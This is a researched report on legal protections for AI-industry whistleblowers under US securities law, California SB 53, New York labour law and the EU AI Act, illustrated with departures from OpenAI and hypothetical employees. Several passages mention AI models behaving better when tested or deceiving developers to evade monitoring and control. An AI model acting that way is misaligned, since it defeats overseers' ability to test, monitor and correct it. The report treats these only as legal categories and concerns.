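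The lawmakers also described an earlier warning, which the New York Times had reported. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention this warning in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar about its security.

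On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors, when run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the two employees were right about the value of better monitoring, although OpenAI may not have been able to build those monitors in time. Their warning is perhaps the clearest case so far of AI insiders foreseeing a specific failure and telling the people who could have prevented it. The warning had too little effect, but the lawmakers did not say that OpenAI had punished either employee.

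### Who resigned and who was dismissed

| How they left | Person | Concern | Main channel | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | Weak security | Open letter, Senate testimony | Whether OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses |
| Resigned | Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products took priority over safety | Managers, then X | How far OpenAI neglected safety |
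| Resigned | Balaji, OpenAI, August 2024 | Copyright | Press interview, essay | Whether fair use covers the training |
| Resigned | Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Safety | Testimony in New York | How serious the risk is |
| Dismissed | Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | Weak security | Memo to board members | Whether he leaked confidential information, and whether the memo cost him his job |
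| Dismissed | Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Adult mode | Colleagues | Whether she discriminated against a colleague, and whether that was the real reason |
| Dismissed | Korbak, OpenAI, October 2026 | Monitorability, outside audits | Contact with METR as part of his job | Whether he exceeded his authority |
| Dismissed | Balesni, OpenAI, October 2026 | Monitorability | Executives, board members, outside safety groups | Whether he shared sensitive details |
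| Dismissed | Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | Pace and safety of development | Public posts | Whether her access to an executive's email was misconduct |

The people who resigned did most of their public speaking after they left, whereas those OpenAI dismissed had raised their concerns while still working there. Leike, however, argued with OpenAI's leaders for some time and left by choice. The two employees who warned about monitoring also raised their concern internally, and the lawmakers' account gives no indication that they lost their jobs. These cases therefore do not show that speaking up inside a company usually leads to dismissal.

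Publicly known cases can't show how often speaking out ends badly, because they are not a random sample. Suppose 200 employees at one company raise concerns, and the company punishes four of them. Three of the four go to the press, and a reporter also learns of one person whom the company treated well. At a second company, only ten employees raise concerns, and the company punishes eight. Three of the eight go to the press, five sign secrecy agreements, and a reporter again learns of one person who came to no harm. The public sees four cases at each company, three of which ended badly, even though the first company punished 2% of the employees who raised concerns and the second punished 80%.

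Real cases can stay hidden. When a manager listens to a tester and delays a launch, nobody has much reason to call a journalist. Someone who was punished may have accepted money in return for silence, or may lack the savings to risk a dispute. The xAI engineer's lawsuit created a court file, but a dispute under OpenAI's 2024 exit contract would have gone to private arbitration. The list also leans heavily towards OpenAI. That could mean that OpenAI treats critics worse than its competitors do, but reporters have also watched it most closely since the exit agreements became public.

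Even a complete list of dismissals would not show why each person was dismissed. Of the five at OpenAI, anywhere from zero to five could be counted as retaliation, depending on which of the company's explanations one accepts.

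## What can an AI employee take to the Securities and Exchange Commission?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US agency that polices the sale of stock and other investments. AI employees can report to it anonymously, even if their NDAs forbid it, and it pays for some of the tips it receives. But its job is to stop companies deceiving investors, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous needs evidence that the company misled its investors.

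### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

In June 2024, a month after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, one or more OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. They remain anonymous and the complaint is confidential. What outsiders know comes mostly from a seven-page letter that their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent to the SEC's chair, and that Senator Chuck Grassley's office passed to the press, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). The law firm's own summary, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations:

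- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up any reward for reporting.

Outsiders can check the last allegation against the exit release, which let people who signed it give information to agencies but not keep any money an agency recovered for them. Permission to inform agencies is hard to reconcile with a requirement to get OpenAI's consent first, so that alleged requirement presumably came from another contract, such as the one employees signed when they joined.

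Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell past and current staff about their rights.

Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August, after his staff twice asked OpenAI for records. Grassley (2024) requested the revised contracts, the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023, and the number of times employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The last figure could have shown whether the consent term was used in practice, although a low number might only mean that employees were afraid to ask.

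A spokesperson replied that OpenAI's policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency and that the company had updated its documents. Press Herald reported at the time that OpenAI had not yet given Grassley's staff the contracts. Grassley set a deadline of 15 August, but no answer to his three questions seems to have become public.

Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. By December 2026, no SEC action against OpenAI over the contracts had become public. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential and can drop one without announcing it, so it may have investigated and found too little evidence to act, or it may never have investigated.

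### The rule against impeding reports

The complaint relies on SEC Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011. The rule forbids "any action to impede" someone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation (Bishop, *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*). This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report. The only exception is for certain information connected with the legal representation of a client. An NDA therefore can't lawfully stop an AI insider from telling the SEC about suspected fraud, even if the evidence is confidential.

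The rule applies to private companies because it begins with "No person", which, as Bishop points out, could seemingly cover anyone. Private companies also sell securities. OpenAI raises money from investors and has let its staff sell units to them. Lying to those buyers can be fraud even if the stock doesn't trade on an exchange.

The SEC brought its first case under Rule 21F-17 in 2015, against the engineering contractor KBR. KBR had required staff to sign a statement that they would get permission from its lawyers before discussing certain internal investigations. It paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that also represented the whistleblower in that case. KBR also agreed to tell employees who had signed the statement that they did not need permission to go to the government.

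The closest match to OpenAI's release is a 2023 case against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. Its separation agreements left former employees the right to take part in government investigations, "but not the right to recover money damages", according to The National Law Review's *SEC Levies Six Figure Fine Against Private Company*. Monolith paid $225,000. Only 22 people had signed the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*, which calls the case the first of its kind against a private company.

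In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000 over a similar waiver in 148 separation agreements. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) explains that the company had removed the waiver before SEC staff contacted it, and that the SEC did not need to find that the company had ever enforced the waiver or deterred anyone. OpenAI therefore could not avoid liability just by showing that it never took back anyone's equity and has since corrected its paperwork.

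The penalties are small. Monolith paid about $10,000 for each agreement and Foot Locker $1,000, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes as a significant drop from many earlier cases. If 500 former OpenAI employees had signed the waiver, the fine at those rates would be between $500,000 and about $5 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. An order to notify everyone who signed would probably do more good, because people who don't know the clause is unlawful may still obey it.

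### Who gets a reward

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to reward people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action that results in more than $1 million in penalties. They share between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. The payments come from a fund financed by penalties, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

To qualify for an award, a person must send the information voluntarily, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject. The information must also be original, meaning it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and doesn't simply repeat a news story. It has to go to the SEC itself, so an engineer who tells only a journalist gets no award, even if the article starts the investigation. Special limits apply to lawyers, senior officers and compliance staff. A compliance officer, for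 example, often has to wait 120 days after alerting the company.

Anyone who wants to stay anonymous and still claim a reward must file through a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity, keeps a signed copy of the form and submits the tip without the client's name. The SEC does not learn who the person is until it is ready to pay the reward.

Most people who apply for an SEC whistleblower award don't get one. In fiscal 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and turned down 275, so about 15% of those who received a final decision succeeded. The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them.

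Payments also vary widely from year to year. They fell from more than $255 million in fiscal 2024 to about $60 million in 2025, and the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But by the end of fiscal 2026 it had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. One person received almost a third of that money, more than $50 million, in a case where a company misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

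Future whistleblower rewards depend on the SEC bringing cases. Its enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

### A worked award

Suppose Nadia's employer, a private AI developer, tells investors in a funding round that outside testers found no serious faults in its new model. Nadia has read the testers' report, which describes several serious faults. She sends the report to the SEC through a lawyer, and the agency eventually collects $12 million from the company.

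Her award must be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. Because the maximum is below $5 million, the SEC presumes that she should get the full 30%. She could lose that presumption if she had waited unreasonably long to report, taken part in the deception, interfered with the company's own reporting system or given the SEC only limited help. If she receives $3.6 million and her lawyer takes a third, she keeps $2.4 million before tax.

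In the earlier example, publishing a warning cost Nadia $955,000 on average. She would need about a 40% chance of this award to cover that loss. An anonymous report should cost her less than a public warning, since the company may never find out who sent it, but she might have to wait years for any award.

A whistleblower would get nothing if the SEC imposed and collected only $900,000, or if it imposed $12 million on a company that could not pay. In fiscal 2025, one whistleblower won an award but received no money because the SEC had collected none.

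### Protection against retaliation

Dodd-Frank also lets employees sue an employer that punishes them for reporting to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said it had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not reported to the SEC.

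Employees who first raise a problem internally, as most companies ask them to, can preserve their claim to a reward by going to the SEC within 120 days. However, Dodd-Frank does not protect them if the company fires them before they go to the SEC.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees who report internally, but it mainly covers listed companies.

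| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Private and listed companies | Listed companies, subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, and some contractors |
| Who must receive the report | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
| First step | Federal court | Complaint to the Labor Department |
| Usual deadline | Six years | 180 days |
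| Lost pay | Double | Single, with interest |
| Can an employment contract force arbitration? | Yes, according to several appeals courts | No |

Sarbanes-Oxley also makes it easier for employees to prove why a company acted against them. Trevor Murray, a research analyst at the bank UBS, said colleagues on the trading desk had pressed him to skew his reports on mortgage securities. He told his supervisor, and UBS dismissed him soon after giving him a strong performance review. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not have to prove UBS meant to retaliate.

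He had to show only that his report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. Under this test, an employee must first prove that they made a protected report, that the employer knew or suspected this, and that the report played some part in the decision, even if other reasons mattered more. The employer then loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. That standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

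The test would make a large difference in a case like Beiermeister's. She disputes OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her. If Sarbanes-Oxley had protected her objections to adult mode, she could have won without proving that OpenAI invented its reason. OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint anyway. But she had warned about harm to users, not fraud, and OpenAI was a private company.

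Even with this test, cases can take many years. UBS dismissed Murray in 2012, and a jury later awarded him about $900,000. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the verdict for a second time and ordered a new trial. The judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" the decision to dismiss him, but the appeals court held that Murray's report must actually have contributed to it. Dodd-Frank forbids retaliation "because of" a report and doesn't mention contributing factors, so retaliation may be harder to prove under that law.

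### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Anthropic's employees gained Sarbanes-Oxley protection when the company went public. Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft already had it because their employer or its parent company is publicly traded. xAI's staff should have it through SpaceX, but OpenAI's staff generally don't.

If a researcher at Anthropic tells a manager that a document for investors misdescribes a safety test, the law now protects the researcher if they reasonably believe the description is fraudulent. Neither law would protect a researcher at OpenAI who did the same until they also reported it to the SEC.

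Listed companies also make many more statements that an insider can check. They publish a prospectus, then annual and quarterly reports, and executives have to certify many of these. The board's audit committee must provide a confidential channel for employees to complain about accounting, but that channel doesn't have to cover model safety.

### Which safety concerns count as deceiving investors

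A safety concern becomes a securities matter when the company has made a false or misleading statement about it that a reasonable investor would think important. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk when it knew that misuse had already happened. An AI developer could mislead investors in the same way by warning that someone "may" steal its model weights when it knows someone already has. A claim that every model passes a test the company has skipped could also qualify, as could a published safety score that staff know is wrong.

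A case based on a company's silence is much harder to build. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence violates the SEC's main anti-fraud rule for misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Lena, who suspects that a model behaves better during tests, would need to find a statement that her evidence contradicts. She might have a case if the company had told investors that its tests reliably detect dangerous behaviour, but probably not if it had said only that it tests its models.

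If a company's prospectus warns that its models could cause a catastrophe, investors can't easily complain that the company hid the danger. A moral objection to building those models at all does not give an employee a securities violation to report.

Sarbanes-Oxley covers somewhat more than the SEC's remit because it also protects reports of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property. An employee of a listed developer might therefore be protected for reporting that the company lied to customers about a safety test to win a contract. Courts have disagreed about whether the fraud must also affect shareholders.

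The SEC is watching AI companies, but mostly their finances and marketing. Its head of enforcement has said the agency is looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) links the SEC's scrutiny to worries about infrastructure spending and circular financing, in which companies fund their own customers.

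In May 2026 ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to vet OpenAI's listing documents carefully, citing reported conflicts between Altman's personal investments and the company's business, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors* (2026) reports that in September the agency sued a New York fund adviser, accusing it of taking at least $1.27 million from funds tied to SpaceX and OpenAI. Neither the request nor the lawsuit concerned the safety of a model.

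A tester who finds that a model helps people make biological weapons could send the SEC proof that the company told investors it did not. The agency could fine the company for the lie, but it could not order the company to withdraw the model.

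## Which disclosures do American laws now in force protect?

An AI insider whose concern does not involve fraud has to rely mainly on state law. Most frontier AI developers are headquartered in California, and several have offices in New York. New York protects almost anyone who works for a company, including contractors, when they report conduct that is dangerous but legal. California's SB 53 protects only some AI safety staff when they make such reports.

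### General whistleblower law in California and New York

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects employees who disclose information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. They can disclose it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, or in testimony before a public body holding an inquiry.

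The section also protects employees whom the employer suspects of reporting, and those who refuse to take part in something illegal. It applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for a tester. Lena, the tester who suspects that a model behaves better when tested, would still need to identify a violation.

An exception lets employers enforce the confidentiality of trade secrets. If the evidence of a violation is itself a trade secret, a court would have to decide how far the exception reaches.

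New York's equivalent, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader. According to the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, it covers current and former employees, and independent contractors with no employees of their own. They can report anything they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can report to a supervisor or a public body, including any member of Congress or a state legislature.

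Before going to a public body, employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is serious and imminent, or they reasonably believe that the supervisor knows about the problem and will not correct it. If Lena worked in New York, her memo to her manager would probably be enough.

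An employee who wins under New York's section 740 can get their job back and recover lost pay, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious. They have two years to sue. A court can make an employee pay the company's legal fees if the claim had no basis. Section 740 lacks the contributing-factor test that California uses, so retaliation may be harder to prove.

### Trade secrets, working conditions and silencing agreements

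The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added an immunity to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter for people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity applies under federal and state trade-secret law and covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Someone who sues over retaliation can also use the trade secret in court if they file it under seal.

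The immunity prevents the company from winning a trade-secret claim against the employee, but not from dismissing them. It also doesn't protect people who break into files.

The federal National Labor Relations Act also protects most private-sector employees when they act together over their pay and working conditions, and it can protect what they tell the press. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors. Testers who jointly complain about exhausting 14-hour days before a launch would have a good claim to protection.

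AI employees would have a much weaker claim to legal protection if they said only that a model was dangerous to the public. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a labour dispute with their station, had handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but did not mention the dispute. AI employees would therefore do better to connect a public complaint about a product to their own working conditions, if the connection is real.

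Most laws against silencing agreements also concern the treatment of workers. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 prevents companies from enforcing NDAs and non-disparagement clauses in sexual harassment and assault disputes if the employee signed them before the dispute arose. California and New York restrict agreements that conceal discrimination or harassment. None of these laws would release a former employee from a promise not to criticise a company's approach to AI risk.

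### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets AI companies write their own safety rules and gives officials some means of checking what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law in full.

The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. More companies have probably passed the threshold since. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting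 the bill that the law would govern developers like itself.

SB 53's own protections are for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death, injury or property damage
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
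- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Lena almost certainly qualifies because she tests models for dangerous behaviour, but an ordinary engineer may not. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition to include security staff, who guard the weights, or restrict it to a few specialists on the safety team. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees.

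A covered employee can report what they have reasonable cause to believe is either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control.

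These figures measure the size of the possible harm, not its probability. A tester who reasonably believes that releasing a model creates a 2% chance of a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people could argue that this is a catastrophic risk. An accident that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would be too small, even if she were certain that a model would cause it. Bad medical advice that killed 200 people one at a time would not qualify either, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and the advice is not one of the three listed behaviours.

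The definition also excludes information that is already public in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and drops in share value. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. Winshell reported in the San Francisco Public Press in 2025 that the law usually protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but the statute doesn't support this reading. Although three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, the law uses that list to determine which employees are covered and what the company must report to the state.

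### Reporting under SB 53

Covered employees can report to the California attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Journalists, private evaluators such as METR, and the public are not on the list.

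The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, is not on the list either. Because the office is a government agency, section 1102.5 still protects employees who report a violation of the law to it, but not employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

Employees can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not guaranteeing confidentiality when employees report outside the company. An older law provides some protection by requiring officials to keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, although the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

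Large developers must provide an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in a report.

An employee can use this process if she believes in good faith what she reports, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. If Lena sincerely reported a weak suspicion and her manager worked out who she was, SB 53 might not protect her. The law does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report.

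Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can either display a notice at work, give new staff the same information and periodically remind remote staff, or they can send every covered employee a written notice each year and get an acknowledgement. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes both the displayed notice and the annual notice as required for all employees, which is more than the statute demands.

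A developer cannot make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53 has no exception for trade secrets. But the federal immunity covers only suspected violations of law, so a company might still try to bring a federal trade-secret claim over a report of a danger that breaks no law.

### Proof and remedies

SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor test as Sarbanes-Oxley, so the burden of proof shifts to the company once the employee shows that a protected report played some part in the punishment.

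The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could keep them in their job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's actions would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. For a safety researcher with $1.5 million of unvested stock, as in Nadia's example, keeping the job could be worth far more than any fine, because the stock would continue to vest. But the company could still dismiss the researcher for unrelated misconduct.

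An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but SB 53 does not specify what other money they can recover. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* expects litigation over this and criticises the lack of a proper time limit for claims. LawAI is more optimistic, reasoning that the Labor Code's existing remedies apply. A dismissed employee could probably also seek damages by arguing that the dismissal violated the public policy behind SB 53.

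The fine for retaliation under section 1102.5 is small, at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the money goes to the employee. By comparison, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules.

Retaliation may be easier to prove when it happens quickly. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* describes a separate section of the Labor Code that creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected activities, including exercising rights under the code. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason for its action.

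### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that outside auditors and red-teamers lost their protection. Changes to the bill also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

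It is unclear who asked for the changes to the whistleblower section. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. The office acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group, and that Anthropic had given technical assistance.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies, and that companies had a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets.

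The trade-secret argument is weak because SB 53 doesn't protect public disclosure. An engineer or contractor with the same rights as Lena could tell officials about a danger but could not rely on SB 53 to publish the evidence. Gandhi's argument about the quality of reports is stronger. LawAI, which criticises the limit, accepts that safety staff are probably best placed to assess these risks. But contractors often do the same testing, and the amendments excluded them regardless of their expertise.

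The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected to rewriting whistleblower law for a single industry. They argued that existing law protects reports of illegal acts so that everyone knows what is covered, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. The worry is reasonable, but New York courts already have to decide what counts as a substantial and specific danger. The groups also claimed that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of dangers to public health, but it mainly protects reports of fraud.

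### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have protected employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The San Francisco Public Press reports that under the signed act New York will instead rely on its existing whistleblower law.

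That omission probably does AI insiders little harm, because section 740 covers more people than SB 53 and does not require a danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Once the RAISE Act is in force, staff will also be able to report a breach of it as a violation of law. But section 740 does not require companies to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### Three disclosures

Suppose Lena, Nadia and Ben work in California for the same large developer. Lena is a safety researcher, Nadia is an engineer with no safety duties, and Ben is a contractor who tests models through his own one-person business.

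**A broken safety commitment.** The company's published safety framework promises two weeks of outside testing before every release. The company releases a model after three days of testing, and all three people tell the attorney general. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the company has broken the law. SB 53 and section 1102.5 both protect Lena, and section 1102.5 protects Nadia.

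Ben probably has no protection under either law. He could argue that he is legally an employee, since California presumes workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise. An agency worker would have a better chance, because section 1102.5 also applies to companies that use an agency's staff.

The result could change if the company had made its promise only in a blog post. Breaking that promise would not automatically violate SB 53, so the three would need to argue that the post was a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company could reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. It could also drop a promise from its framework before a launch, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

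**A dangerous but lawful release.** This time the company follows its framework and describes its tests accurately. The tests show that the model gives expert-level help with making a virus that could kill thousands of people, but the company releases the model anyway. SB 53 protects Lena if she reports this to the attorney general. Nadia has no violation to report, so neither California law protects her, even if she has seen the same results. Ben has no protection either.

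Lena's original concern is less certain to qualify. She would have to either connect the model's better behaviour during tests to a specific danger of mass harm, or argue that the model was deceiving the company to get around its monitoring and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. If that second argument held, the company would have had to report an incident to the state within 15 days, and she could report its failure to do so as a violation.

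Even a protected report might not stop the release. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law.

**A general warning posted online.** Each of them writes on X, "AI companies are racing to build something that could kill everyone, and governments should stop them." The post reveals no secrets, but none of the whistleblower statutes protects it, because it goes to the public and identifies no particular violation or danger. The First Amendment doesn't stop a private employer from punishing someone for the post, because it restrains only the government. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which might help Lena and Nadia because the post calls for government action. Ben's client could decline to renew his contract.

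In New York, section 740 would treat the three much more alike:

| Disclosure | Lena, safety researcher, California | Nadia, engineer, California | Ben, independent contractor, California | Any of them in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken commitment, reported to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably, after telling a supervisor |
| Dangerous but lawful release, reported to the attorney general | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | No | No | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific, usually after telling a supervisor |
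| General warning posted online | Not as whistleblowing; perhaps as political activity | Not as whistleblowing; perhaps as political activity | No | Not as whistleblowing |

### SB 53's first year

No case of an employee using SB 53's protections appears to have become public by December 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed it in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). An employee's report could have contributed to the investigation without outsiders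 knowing, because such reports are exempt from public-records requests.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October would find it hard to get protection under SB 53. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees because of their safety work. But METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so SB 53 would not protect what the researchers told them. It is more likely to protect Balesni's discussions with executives, since a report to someone with authority over him can qualify. He would still have to show that he reported a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, and that this contributed to his dismissal.

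From 1 January 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the employee disclosures his office has reviewed.

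## What do European law and the pending American bills add?

Since August 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act to officials and, in some cases, to the press. The main bill before the US Congress would let engineers, contractors and safety staff warn officials about a danger even if no law has been broken. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

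### The EU directive and the AI Act

The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires EU member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) extends the directive to breaches of the act itself. This protection began on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but FaceUp, which sells reporting software, lists no delay for Article 87.

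The directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. It therefore covers Ben, the contractor whom California's laws probably leave out.

Insiders can report a breach within the company or directly to an official authority. The directive encourages them to try the company first if it can deal with the problem and they don't fear retaliation, but they keep their protection if they skip that step.

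Public disclosure has stricter conditions. An insider can normally go public only after reporting to an authority and seeing no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an authority would probably not deal with it effectively. These rules resemble the last-resort principle in the right-to-warn letter, except that the directive sets deadlines.

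If an employer punishes someone who made a protected report, the employer must prove that it had another, justified reason. The employer cannot use an NDA as a defence if the insider reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

The insider still has to report a breach, not just a danger. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so releasing a dangerous model may be a breach. If she worked in Dublin, Lena, the tester who suspects that a model behaves better when tested, could argue that her employer had failed to assess that risk properly. Her case would be weaker if the company had not yet released the model, because the AI Act exempts much research and testing before release.

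The directive takes effect through each member state's own law. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but probably can't use the directive to challenge a dismissal in California.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can write in any official EU language and attach documents in any relevant format. They can also answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

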